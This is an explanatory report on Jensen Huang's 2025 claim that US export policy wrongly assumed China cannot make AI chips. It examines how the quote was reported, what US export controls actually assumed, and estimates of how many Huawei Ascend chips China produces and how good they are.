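# Jensen Huang's remark that US policy wrongly assumed China cannot make AI chips

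## What did Jensen Huang say, and where did he say it?

On 28 May 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, told investors on the company's quarterly results call that the United States "has based its policy on the assumption that China cannot make AI chips". He added, "That assumption was always questionable, and now it's clearly wrong." Both quotations come from the corrected transcript, NVIDIA's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), which is labelled 2026 because Nvidia's financial year runs well ahead of the calendar. Huang made the remark in his opening statement, before taking analysts' questions, so the company had probably prepared it in advance.

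An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia had revenue of $44 billion in that quarter, $39 billion of it from data centres, where most AI chips go. Huang co-founded the company and still runs it. He resigned in November 2026 but returned eleven days later that month, according to The New Indian Express' *Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026).

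Huang was attacking US export controls, which forbid the sale of listed goods abroad or require a government licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The US first imposed broad controls on chips for China in October 2022 and has closed loopholes since, as Fortune (2025) noted three weeks before the call. The Chinese company with the most to gain from Nvidia's absence is Huawei, a large technology firm whose Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's.

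In the remark, Huang says only that China can make AI chips. People who quote it tend to conflate this with two other claims, that China can make enough good chips and that the US should therefore sell it more. Huang does argue for selling more in the rest of his statement, but he largely skips how many good chips China can produce.

### The H20 and the money

The immediate cause was the H20, which SiliconANGLE (2025) describes as a scaled-down version of Nvidia's H100, designed to fit the US rules of the time. According to Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, the company had sold the H20 for over a year with the Biden administration's approval. On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the chip and allowed no grace period for selling off stock. The H20 had no market outside China, so Nvidia could not sell its remaining stock elsewhere.

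Kress said on the call that Nvidia had booked $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter before 9 April, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and for purchases it had already committed to. For the next quarter, it expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales and forecast total revenue of $45 billion. The $2.5 billion and $8 billion in lost sales add up to the $10.5 billion that Sternlicht (2025) reported the same evening in *Nvidia’s CEO blasted Trump policy that will cost the company $10.5 billion*.

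Nvidia had expected the charge to be $5.5 billion, but it was lower because the company could reuse some materials. The difference helps date quotations, since Huang was still using the higher figure in Taipei the week before.

The $50 billion figure was a forecast for the whole Chinese market. Kress said Nvidia believed the Chinese market for AI accelerators would grow to nearly $50 billion. A few minutes later, Huang spoke of "the $50 billion China market" as something that already existed and was now closed to American firms. Nvidia had been planning for $7 billion or $8 billion a quarter from its own H20 business, or roughly $30 billion a year. Losing those sales gave Huang an obvious interest in the argument he was making. Fortune (2025) reported in October that he was describing Nvidia as "100% out of China".

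### The argument around the sentence

Huang began by saying that China is one of the largest AI markets, that half of the world's AI researchers are based there, and that the platform that wins China is "positioned to lead globally". He uses "platform" to mean chips together with the software that developers write for them.

He then said that China already has AI and that its AI "moves on with or without US chips". For him, the open question was whether one of the world's largest AI markets would run on American technology. The transcript then reads "It has to compute to train and deploy advanced models", which is probably an error for "It has *the* compute". That sounds almost the same and makes much more sense, since "compute" is the industry's term for computing power. If that is what Huang said, he did address quantity, claiming that China already had enough computing power for advanced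 models. But he did not say that the computing power was Chinese-made. A week earlier he had told reporters that DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose open model had impressed the industry that winter, "was built on Nvidia".

Huang then claimed that export controls protect the firms they are meant to hold back. "Shielding Chinese chipmakers from US competition", he said, strengthens them abroad and weakens America. He explained the mechanism more clearly in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), recorded nine days before the call. The more machines run a platform, the more developers write for it, and their work makes the platform more useful, which increases sales of the machines. If Nvidia is absent from China, a Chinese platform gains those developers and sales instead, and Chinese companies then take it to other countries. This is a serious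 argument about computing markets, but it depends on Chinese firms being able to supply the machines, which Huang took for granted.

Huang then made the remark about AI chips and supported it with one line: "China has enormous manufacturing capability." He named no Chinese chip at this point and gave no figure for output or performance. Nobody disputes China's manufacturing capability, but it is weak evidence that China can make AI chips, because a country can lead the world in manufacturing and still struggle with the few steps that an AI chip depends on.

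He closed the passage by saying that export controls should strengthen US platforms and "not drive half of the world's AI talent to rivals". He had described that half differently in the Stratechery interview, where he said that half of the world's AI researchers *are Chinese* and pointed to those working at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, all Western laboratories. On the call, he said that half were *based in China*. Banning shipments to China would not drive Chinese researchers in California to Huawei.

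The Stack, a technology news site, called the opening "unusually fiery" at the time. Sternlicht noted that Huang criticised "US policy" without naming Trump, who had just stopped Huang's sales, and mentioned Trump only to praise him, including for dropping another chip rule.

### What he said at Computex

Huang made the remark the week after Computex, the annual computer trade show in Taipei, but it is easily misplaced there because he attacked the same controls at the show. The events, all in 2025, happened in this order.

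- 19 May, keynote. Huang spoke to more than 4,000 people at the Taipei Music Center. Caulfield (2025), in *NVIDIA CEO Envisions AI Infrastructure Industry Worth ‘Trillions of Dollars’*, Nvidia's own account, gives the theme as AI becoming infrastructure, like electricity or the internet.
- 19 May, interview. Straight after the keynote he talked to Ben Thompson, who writes the Stratechery newsletter, and called the H20 ban "deeply painful".
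- 21 May, press session. He took questions from international reporters and said: "all in all, the export control was a failure".
- 28 May, earnings call. He said that US policy rested on the assumption that China cannot make AI chips.

The press session matters most here because parts of it closely resemble the call. Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025) printed a long partial transcript. Huang argued that the controls had failed because Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in four years, Chinese researchers had carried on regardless, and the controls had given local companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to speed up.

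Later in the session, a reporter asked about Chinese start-ups that design their own AI chips. Huang replied that a data centre, unlike a phone, has space for extra chips, so if one falls short, use two, and if two fall short, use four. This takes more electricity, but in China power is cheap and land plentiful, so buyers who were denied the H20 would buy more chips from the start-ups and from Huawei. This is the closest he came to discussing quality in the printed exchanges. He more or less grants that each Chinese chip is weaker, so his answer works only if China can make two or four times as many of them.

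In Taipei, Huang also criticized a different assumption, the one behind the AI diffusion rule. This January 2025 regulation sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI chips, and the Trump administration had dropped it earlier in May. When a Wall Street Journal reporter asked about the rule, Huang said that its "fundamental assumption" had been that the United States was the only provider of AI, and that this was obviously untrue. His remarks in Taipei and on the call came within eight days, but the one on the call concerned only AI chips and China, rather than AI technology as a whole and a rule for most of the world.

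Some reports further blurred what Huang said and where he said it. RTHK's *Nvidia boss brands US chip curbs on China as 'failure'* (2025), which carried a Reuters story, printed the "failure" line and the line about the diffusion rule's flawed assumptions back to back. In the Tom's Hardware transcript, they come from separate answers, the first about China and the H20, the second about the diffusion rule. FTV News' *Jensen Huang calls US chip export control under Joe Biden ‘a failure’* (2025) reported that Huang was calling Biden's export ban a failure, though it also reported that the question was about the $5.5 billion loss, which came from Trump's restriction of the H20. The BBC's *Nvidia boss calls US chip policy a 'failure'* (2025) illustrated a story about the press session with a photograph of the keynote.

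Another phrase from that week, "deeply uninformed", did get linked to the wrong event. Huang used it in the Stratechery interview to describe anyone who thought that banning the H20 would cut off China's ability to do AI. Dao Insights' *50% AI researchers are Chinese* (2025) opens with the 19 May keynote, then quotes this phrase and "deeply painful" without mentioning an interview, so readers will naturally assume that he said both on stage. The Chinese news site Huanqiu (2025) also combined the interview and the keynote in a single article, and it misreported a number. Huang had told Thompson that getting American chips back into China was about 90% of the remaining policy work. Huanqiu wrote that by losing China, Nvidia had lost 90% of the *global* market, though H20 sales were about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter when the ban came.

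The press was more careful with the sentence about AI chips. Sternlicht attributed it to the earnings call within hours, as did KrASIA, an English-language outlet covering Asian business. KrASIA also noted that Huang spoke after news that Washington had told makers of chip-design software to stop selling to China. Huang may have said something similar in Taipei, since the Tom's Hardware transcript has gaps and stops before the session ended, but the wording that people quote is from 28 May.

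### How the wording changed

The date mostly survived. The words did less well, and some of the changes matter more than others.

GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO takes a shot at U.S. policy* quotes Huang as saying that the US assumed China "cannot make any chips", and that this is now "very wrong". Replacing "clearly" with "very" shifts the meaning slightly, from how plain the evidence is to how large the error is. But replacing "AI" with "any", most likely a mishearing, changes the claim completely. China has made ordinary chips for years, and a government that thought otherwise would be foolish. In this version, Huang would be right even if China could not make AI chips, which are much harder to make.

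*Jensen Huang's Sharp Criticism*, an English article from the Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily, words the assumption as China "cannot develop AI on its own", which leaves out chips. A good Chinese model would be enough, or nearly enough, to refute this version, and there were several by May 2025. It would not refute the original assumption that China cannot make AI chips, because a Chinese laboratory can train a good model on Nvidia hardware, as DeepSeek did.

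The Hong Kong financial site Finet published a Chinese translation of most of the speech. It translates "clearly wrong" as "completely wrong" (完全錯誤), and "always questionable" as never able to stand up to scrutiny. Both changes make Huang sound surer than he was, but they don't change what he was talking about. The key sentence says the US assumed that "a certain big country" (某大國) could not make AI chips, but the next sentence names China, so the reference is clear. Finet also blames American tariff policy for the lost $50 billion market, when the cause was an export control.

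The worst change in Finet's Chinese text comes a few lines earlier, in the claim about shielding. Huang complained that the controls protect Chinese chipmakers from American competition, giving Huawei a captive market. Finet has him objecting to the US shutting out other countries' chipmakers to protect American competitiveness, which is close to the reverse and would lead readers to think the policy keeps Huawei out.

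KrASIA quoted the sentence exactly, but its opening line says that Washington was "clearly wrong" to make that assumption. Huang was a little more generous. He called the assumption "always questionable" and "now" wrong, which allows that it may once have been defensible.

The Stack's paraphrase, that China "could not make its own AI chips", is close to Huang's words, but the article ties the assumption to the new restrictions of April 2025. Sternlicht also read the remark as an attack on the Trump administration's latest controls. Huang had just been talking about the H20, which supports that reading. But he said only "its policy", which could equally refer to all the controls since October 2022.

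## Did US policy assume that China could not make AI chips?

US officials expected China to struggle to make enough good AI chips, and the ban on selling it Nvidia's best chips depended on that expectation. But they did not literally assume that China could make none. Between October 2022 and May 2025, they wrote several rules directed at Chinese AI chips, which would have made little sense if they thought China could not make any.

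How accurate Huang's remark is therefore depends on what US policy assumed. Taken literally, his remark means that it assumed China cannot make AI chips at all. A weaker assumption is that China cannot make them in the numbers and quality it needs. A still weaker one is that export controls will slow China down and preserve an American lead, which could be true even if China had a large AI chip industry.

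### Chips and the machines that make them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. Its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), says the controls were meant to restrict China's ability "to both purchase and manufacture" certain high-end chips.

To limit China's purchases of powerful AI chips and computers containing them, BIS required sellers to get a licence and said it would refuse most applications. The restriction works only while Chinese buyers lack a good substitute. If Huawei could sell them as many equally good chips as they wanted at the same price, banning Nvidia's chips would cost Nvidia money but hardly affect Chinese AI.

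To limit chip manufacturing in China, BIS required a licence to supply factories there that make advanced chips. For logic chips, which do calculations, this meant the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer (smaller numbers mean more advanced processes). BIS would generally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories and judge foreign-owned ones case by case. Americans also needed a licence to help any of these factories. In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips need beside the processor and that few companies can make.

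The manufacturing controls rest on nearly the opposite of the assumption Huang described. Withholding chipmaking machines would be pointless if China could not use them to make chips, as would withholding HBM if China had no processors to pair with it. The controls rest instead on the assumption that China cannot yet make the machines or the memory itself.

In the introduction to its 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that China was "developing and producing advanced integrated circuits" for weapons systems, and that an ability to produce such chips domestically would harm US interests. Officials therefore regarded Chinese production of advanced chips as a danger to prevent. They may not have thought China was already making AI chips, since "integrated circuits" covers far more than those.

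The same rule covered Chinese-designed AI chips. Many chip companies own no factory and send their designs to a manufacturer, sometimes abroad. BIS required a licence to send AI chip designs out of China if the designer had used certain US-controlled software, on the grounds that earlier Chinese-designed chips had ended up supporting China's military. So by 2022 BIS already assumed that Chinese companies could *design* AI chips. Manufacturing them in China is a separate and harder task, and Huang's word "make" could refer to either.

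### What BIS told its critics

In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 13 Chinese companies to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that others may not supply with US-controlled goods without a licence. Ten of the 13 bear the name of Biren or Moore Threads, two Chinese chip designers. According to its *Entity List Additions* (2023), BIS listed all 13 because they were involved in developing "advanced computing integrated circuits", the official term for AI chips. Officials would have been unlikely to blacklist companies for developing AI chips if they thought that China could never make them.

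BIS also revised the chip controls that month and replied to public comments on the original version. The replies are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which shares its main title with the 2022 rule. One commenter predicted that if China needed more advanced chips for military AI, it would probably manage to make them, "at significant cost and on a slower timeline". BIS answered that the most advanced weapons do need advanced chips, but did not dispute the prediction. Another commenter wanted more notice of new rules. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire the equipment they needed to reach advanced generations of chipmaking. BIS would have had no reason to worry about this if it thought those buyers could not make advanced chips.

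A third reply from BIS is the best evidence for Huang's claim. A commenter complained that the controls had given China's own materials suppliers a significant boost. BIS said it knew Chinese firms might fill the gaps, and that it had aimed the controls at "key gateway items" that China needed but that "are not indigenously manufactured in China". AI chips were among the controlled goods, which suggests BIS believed China was not making chips of that class.

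This is close to the assumption Huang described, but not the same. The question was about materials, and BIS did not mention AI chips in its answer. More importantly, a country that does not make something may still be able to. BIS promised to keep watching and adjust the controls, and asked the public for information on what Chinese companies could produce. It did not say in any of these replies that China could not make AI chips. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary in charge of BIS, did not say so either, even when a Chinese chip embarrassed her that autumn.

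### "At scale"

While Raimondo was visiting China in August 2023, Huawei launched a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. The Biden administration had meant its controls to deny China 7-nanometre technology for years, according to Radio Free Asia (2023). According to Bloomberg's *Raimondo Says Huawei’s Chip Breakthrough Is Years Behind US Tech* (2024), the chip was generations ahead of where Washington had hoped to stop China. Security experts had believed that China lacked the tools to make such a chip, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Upset’ Raimondo reassures Congress that China cannot build advanced chips ‘at scale’*.

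Huang has a point. Many people in Washington underestimated Chinese chipmaking, and a 7-nanometre process is good enough for AI chips as well as phones. But the equipment controls were meant to hold China at an older generation of chipmaking, which is different from assuming that it was stuck there. The controls fell short of that goal.

Raimondo testified to a House committee on 19 September. "We don't have any evidence that they can manufacture seven nanometer at scale", she said, according to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, and she called this the only good news. It is the clearest official statement of the belief that China could not make enough advanced chips, but it is cautious. She was talking about a phone chip, and she said only that she had no evidence of mass production, though the Examiner's headline used the word "cannot".

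Later in the hearing, when asked about America's dependence on Taiwan, Raimondo said that "AI consumes massive numbers of chips" and that making a small number was no use. She did not connect the two remarks, but together they make a reasonable case for the controls, since a small number of 7-nanometre chips would not advance Chinese AI very much.

She was more confident about quality. In April 2024, she argued in CBS News' *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on U.S. microchip production* that Huawei's chip showed the controls were working, because it was "years behind what we have in the United States". When the interviewer asked whether "we" meant Taiwan, where most of the advanced chips are made, Raimondo replied, "Fair". She was judging the policy by how far behind China was, so she could count even a new Chinese chip as a success.

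### Keeping a lead

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had set that standard three weeks before the first controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project* (Sullivan, 2022), he said the US used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies. He said it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He also described a competitor that was determined to overtake the US and willing to spend almost without limit.

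The belief that controls would slow China and preserve a lead has the best claim to be official policy. When a commenter quoted Sullivan's speech in 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the October 2022 controls were consistent with it. Sullivan's argument does not depend on China being unable to make AI chips. If anything, he wanted the largest possible lead because he expected China to keep advancing.

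In a *Foreign Affairs* essay after he left office, Sullivan described an assumption similar to the one Huang criticized. He wrote that for decades US policy had treated China as a copycat that lagged in innovation and depended on Western technology, and that Americans had thought their lead was durable, perhaps even self-sustaining. But he was writing about China policy in general, and the chip controls broke with this attitude, since a self-sustaining lead would not need export controls to protect it.

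### The diffusion rule and the warning about Ascend

The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, in its last days in office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The US and 18 close allies could get AI chips almost freely, while most other countries each faced a cap on the total computing power they could import. The rule largely shut out China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it also restricted exports of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced closed models. The rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration began rescinding it two days earlier.

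The rule changed little for China, which was already under tight controls. The new risk was that middle-tier countries that reached their caps might turn to Chinese suppliers instead. The caps could work if China made AI chips but had few to spare, so policymakers did not have to assume that China made none, even for this rule.

On the day the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it issued three pieces of guidance, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). One of them, *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), warned that three Chinese AI chips, Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, were "likely developed or produced in violation of U.S. export controls".

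BIS reasoned that any Chinese chip this powerful had probably been designed with American software, made with equipment derived from American technology, or both. If so, Huawei or its manufacturer would have needed one US licence to send the design to the factory and another to send the finished chips back. General Prohibition 10, a clause in the export regulations, forbids people to buy, use or service goods they know to involve a violation. BIS therefore warned companies in the US and abroad that using an Ascend chip without permission could lead to fines or imprisonment. It made an exception for anyone who obtained a chip only to test what it could do.

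Huang made his remark fifteen days later. By then, the US government had published the model numbers of three Chinese AI chips and threatened their users with prison, so it plainly thought China could make such chips.

The warning is weaker evidence that BIS thought China could make AI chips *unaided*. The guidance applied to Chinese-designed chips whether they were made inside or outside China, and BIS's legal argument relied on American technology having gone into them. BIS had blacklisted Biren and Moore Threads a year and a half before the warning, which counts against the possible defense that officials had only just noticed the competition. That defense would otherwise fit Huang's claim that the assumption was "now" clearly wrong.

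### Why ban the H20?

A better argument for Huang's claim is that the policy depended on this assumption even if no official stated it. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted even the H20, a deliberately weakened chip. If Chinese companies could buy something as good from Huawei, the restriction would only move sales from Nvidia to Huawei. So whoever imposed it must have believed that they could not. When the US bans only the best chips, officials can say that China makes AI chips, but not such good ones. That is harder to say when the ban covers a weakened chip.

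This shows that the policy assumed a shortage in China, but not that it assumed China made no AI chips, because the aim could have been to reduce China's total computing power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese factories add 40 units of computing power a year and Nvidia adds 60, with weaker chips counting as fewer units. A ban on Nvidia's chips cuts the total from 100 to 40. If Chinese factories then add another 20, the total recovers only to 60. The ban reduces the total unless they replace all 60 lost units, so it can succeed even while China makes its own chips.

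The sum also explains why the US controlled both chips and equipment. Chip controls take away the 60 imported units, while controls on equipment and HBM make it harder for Chinese factories to replace them. The equipment and HBM controls would be unnecessary if China could not make AI chips.

However, the aim of limiting China's total computing power is partly an inference. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security said it aimed to restrict China's access to advanced chips for military and surveillance purposes. It also complained that China deliberately mixes civilian and military industry, which makes it hard to tell who will use a product for what. If the US cannot separate military buyers from the rest, the obvious alternative is to limit the supply to all Chinese buyers.

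Huang's platform argument is a more serious objection because it concerns the ban's long-term effects. Chinese factories might replace only 20 of the 60 units in the first year, but if the ban keeps bringing them customers and developers, after several years they might replace all 60 and start exporting. The equipment and HBM controls would have to hold them back for that long, and SMIC had already made a 7-nanometre chip despite such controls.

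## Can China make AI chips, how many and how good?

China can make AI chips, but far fewer than Nvidia, and much weaker ones. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. When Huang made his remark in May 2025, Huawei was building its best AI chip with Taiwanese processors and South Korean memory, which weakened even the claim that China could make AI chips at all.

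### What goes into an AI chip

To make an AI chip, companies design it, print the design onto silicon, add memory and package the parts together. China is strong at design. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited manufacturing capacity as a more immediate problem for Chinese chipmakers than chip design.

Printing the chips is harder. A factory prints the design many times onto a silicon wafer, then cuts the wafer into dies, the small rectangles that do the calculating. Nvidia uses TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that has the newest printing machines, known as lithography machines. Export controls keep those machines out of China, so China's SMIC prints its finest layers in several passes on older imported ones, which takes longer and spoils more dies. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production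 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips.

Memory has been the worst bottleneck. Without enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply it with data, a processor sits idle. Nvidia buys its HBM from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and from Micron in the US. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce HBM in volume. Chinese firms prepared for the shortage by stockpiling foreign HBM. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 13 million stacks of it in China, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The firm's report, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), found that Samsung had shipped 7 million of those stacks in the month between Washington announcing HBM controls and enforcing them.

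China is strong in packaging, which joins the dies and the memory into one unit. Chinese firms have done packaging for foreign chip companies for decades.

### Who made Huawei's chips?

Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, according to Patel and colleagues. Those totals include dies from SMIC and TSMC. Huawei got more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC through a shell company, in violation of US export controls.

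The exact split is uncertain, but TSMC could have made the processor in every Ascend that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. The 910C uses two dies and the older 910B uses one. Most of the 2024 chips were 910Bs, and 653,000 of the 2025 chips were 910Cs, so the two years' shipments needed roughly 2 million dies. If a fifth of chips fail in packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would have needed between 2.5 and 2.8 million.

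SMIC probably didn't make all of the 910Cs. Patel and colleagues expected it to produce more dies in 2025 than Huawei had memory for, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) raised the possibility that SMIC had made few 910Cs or none. The House Select Committee on China (2025) cited a teardown of the 910C that found TSMC dies and Korean memory, and doubted that China could make the chip at scale, "or even at all". A teardown covers only a few samples, so it can't establish SMIC's share of the dies either. Still, the 910C, the best Chinese AI chip on sale when Huang spoke, was poor evidence for China's "enormous manufacturing capability".

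The evidence is much better now. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, and that about a million could use Chinese memory. Half of the 1.5 million are Ascend 950PRs, which have SMIC dies and probably CXMT memory. China can now make an AI chip without foreign dies or memory, though it still needs imported machines.

### How good are they?

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek researchers found that the 910C performed about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has less processing power on paper than the 910C. Its two dies are about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the dies smaller to improve yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A single defect can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to contain one.

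Published comparisons of the 950 differ widely. It is roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), while Epoch AI rates it at half an H100. The H100 and H200 have similar processing power, so the gap between these ratings probably comes from the number format. AI chips can calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers. The 950 runs at about half the H100's speed with 8-bit numbers. It doubles its speed with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 and H200 have no built-in support for, so it roughly matches them. Nvidia's newer B300 supports 4-bit numbers and is nearly seven times as fast as the 950 with them.

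The 950 looks better on price. Epoch AI assumes that the version with HBM, the 950DT, costs about $20,000, half as much as a B300. Per dollar, a buyer would get less than a third as much calculation but about the same memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between memory and processor. The chip could therefore be decent value for AI work that depends more on bandwidth.

Software is another weakness. DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascends, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

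On 10 June 2025, thirteen days after Huang's remark, the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, published a front-page interview with Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei. "Our single chips still lag behind the U.S. by a generation", he said, as Tom's Hardware quoted him, adding that the US had exaggerated Huawei's achievements. The interviewer had asked about American action against Ascend chips, so Ren had a reason to make Huawei sound harmless. But he was also trying to reassure Chinese readers, telling them there was "no need to worry about the chip problem", according to TechCentral's *Huawei bets on brains over brawn in AI chip race* (2025).

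If anything, the gap was larger than "a generation", since Nvidia had already moved on from the H100's generation and the 910C did not match the H100. Lim (2025) reported in *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls* that Ren was counting on packaging and stacking chips to keep up, but Huawei does not plan to stack processor dies in an Ascend until 2030, according to Epoch AI.

### From wafers to computing power

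A rough calculation shows how yield and memory limit output. I made up the number of wafers and derived the yield from Epoch AI's example, in which a factory where 70% of small phone dies work would get only 12% of very large ones to work. At the same defect rate, about 35% of dies the size of the 950's would work. About 140 dies that size fit on a wafer.

- 10,000 wafers a month × 140 dies × 35% yield = 490,000 working dies.
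- 490,000 dies ÷ 2 per chip × 80% packaging yield = 196,000 chips a month, or about 2.4 million a year.
- 2.4 million chips × half an H100 each = the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s a year.

If the dies were as large as the 910C's, only about 80 would fit on a wafer and 18% would work. SMIC would get 14 good dies from each wafer instead of 49, so Huawei had a strong reason to shrink them.

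SMIC could probably spare 10,000 wafers. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated its capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. But the chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the team expected CXMT to make only enough that year for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

### How many does Huawei make?

The lowest estimate came from the US government. Two weeks after Huang's remark, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Other estimates for that year were up to four times as high. Kessler also warned against "a false sense of security", because China was catching up quickly.

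| Estimate | Date | Ascends in 2025 | Ascends in 2026 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, in Bloomberg Law | June 2025 | 200,000 | none given | Government assessment |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | Under 1 million without more foreign HBM | Tracks dies and memory through the supply chain |
| Council on Foreign Relations | December 2025 | 400,000 (high case 800,000) | 1 million (high case 2 million) | Takes the high end of public estimates, then doubles it for the high case |
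| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Adds up the memory available for each model of chip |

Kessler may have left out chips with dies from TSMC, since he was talking about Huawei's production capacity. Patel and colleagues called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". The Council on Foreign Relations credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but that is close to the number SemiAnalysis expected Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to support in 2026.

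The forecasts for 2026 also differ. Patel and colleagues expected output to fall as the foreign HBM ran out, whereas Epoch AI thinks it will nearly double. The main reason is the 950PR, which probably uses a slower type of memory that China already makes in large amounts. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei aimed the 950PR at the stage where a model reads a prompt, which needs less bandwidth than writing the answer. This let it make more chips, but half of them are less versatile.

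Estimates of computing power agree more closely. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, against 23 million for Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations puts Huawei at about 4% of Nvidia's output even in its high case. Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* estimates that the US would produce 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China in 2026, assuming no exports or smuggling. In Senate testimony, Feith (2026) cited another estimate from the institute that puts Huawei at 1% to 2% of US production.

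The Council on Foreign Relations and SemiAnalysis both argue for keeping export controls, so they have some reason to emphasise China's weakness. But even if Epoch AI had underestimated Huawei's output by a factor of three, Huawei would still produce only about an eighth as much as Nvidia.

Huang has given a much higher figure for Chinese production. "They now manufacture millions of AI chips", he said in a Fox News interview in autumn 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia chief says US underestimated China's tech advancements*, which took the quotation from Russian news agencies. No estimate in the table puts Huawei above a million for that year. "Millions" would have been right for dies, and may be right for finished chips in 2026, once other Chinese designers' chips are added to Huawei's 1.5 million. Even then, each chip is so weak that the number of chips is a poor guide to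 computing power.

### Can buyers just use more chips?

Huang suggested at Computex that buyers could make up for weak chips by using two or four of them, and Huawei already does this. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's NVL72 has 72 chips. The House Select Committee on China accepted that Huawei's system beats Nvidia's on a single-system benchmark, but noted that Huawei's needs more than five times as many chips.

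By linking many chips, a laboratory can get a powerful machine even if no Chinese company makes a powerful chip. Besides using more electricity, such a machine is more complex. Data has to travel between more chips, there are more switches and cables that can fail, and the software has to keep closely related work on neighbouring chips. Huawei's next system is due to link 8,192 chips, but Epoch AI points out that distant ones will have to communicate over shared and possibly congested connections.

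However, linking chips does not increase the number available. The committee's letter quotes SemiAnalysis as saying that "China has no power constraints, just silicon constraints." If Huawei makes 800,000 chips a year, each with 60% of an H100's computing power, China gains the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, however buyers arrange them. A company that uses four chips instead of one leaves three fewer for everyone else. All the 910Cs Huawei shipped in 2025 would have filled about 1,700 CloudMatrix systems.

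Huang was talking about the ban on the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power. A single 910C is faster than an H20 at raw calculation, so one might be enough to replace it. Replacing a B300 would take about seven Ascend 950s at 4-bit calculation. In both cases, the buyer would have to be able to get the Chinese chips.

### What market share measures

Huang often uses market share as evidence that the controls have failed. At Computex he cited Nvidia's fall from 95% to 50% of the Chinese market. By October he was saying "We went from 95% market share to 0%" (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*).

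Analysts give higher figures for 2025. Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, puts Nvidia's share at 55% (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*). The brokerage Bernstein puts it at about 40%, roughly level with Huawei, according to ABC News. Both figures cover the whole year, including the billions of dollars' worth of H20s Nvidia sold in China before the April ban, so they can be far above zero even if Nvidia was selling nothing there by October. The two estimates may differ because they measure different things, such as money spent in one and chips sold in the other.

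Bernstein expects Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to fall to about 8% in 2026 and Huawei's to rise to about 50%. Huawei's larger share would not necessarily mean that China is making more chips, because a ban on Nvidia's sales raises Chinese firms' share even if their output stays the same. If Chinese buyers get 50 chips from Nvidia and 50 from Chinese firms, and Nvidia then has to stop selling, the Chinese firms' share doubles to 100% but the buyers get half as many chips. Beijing has also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips, which lowers Nvidia's share regardless of Chinese output.

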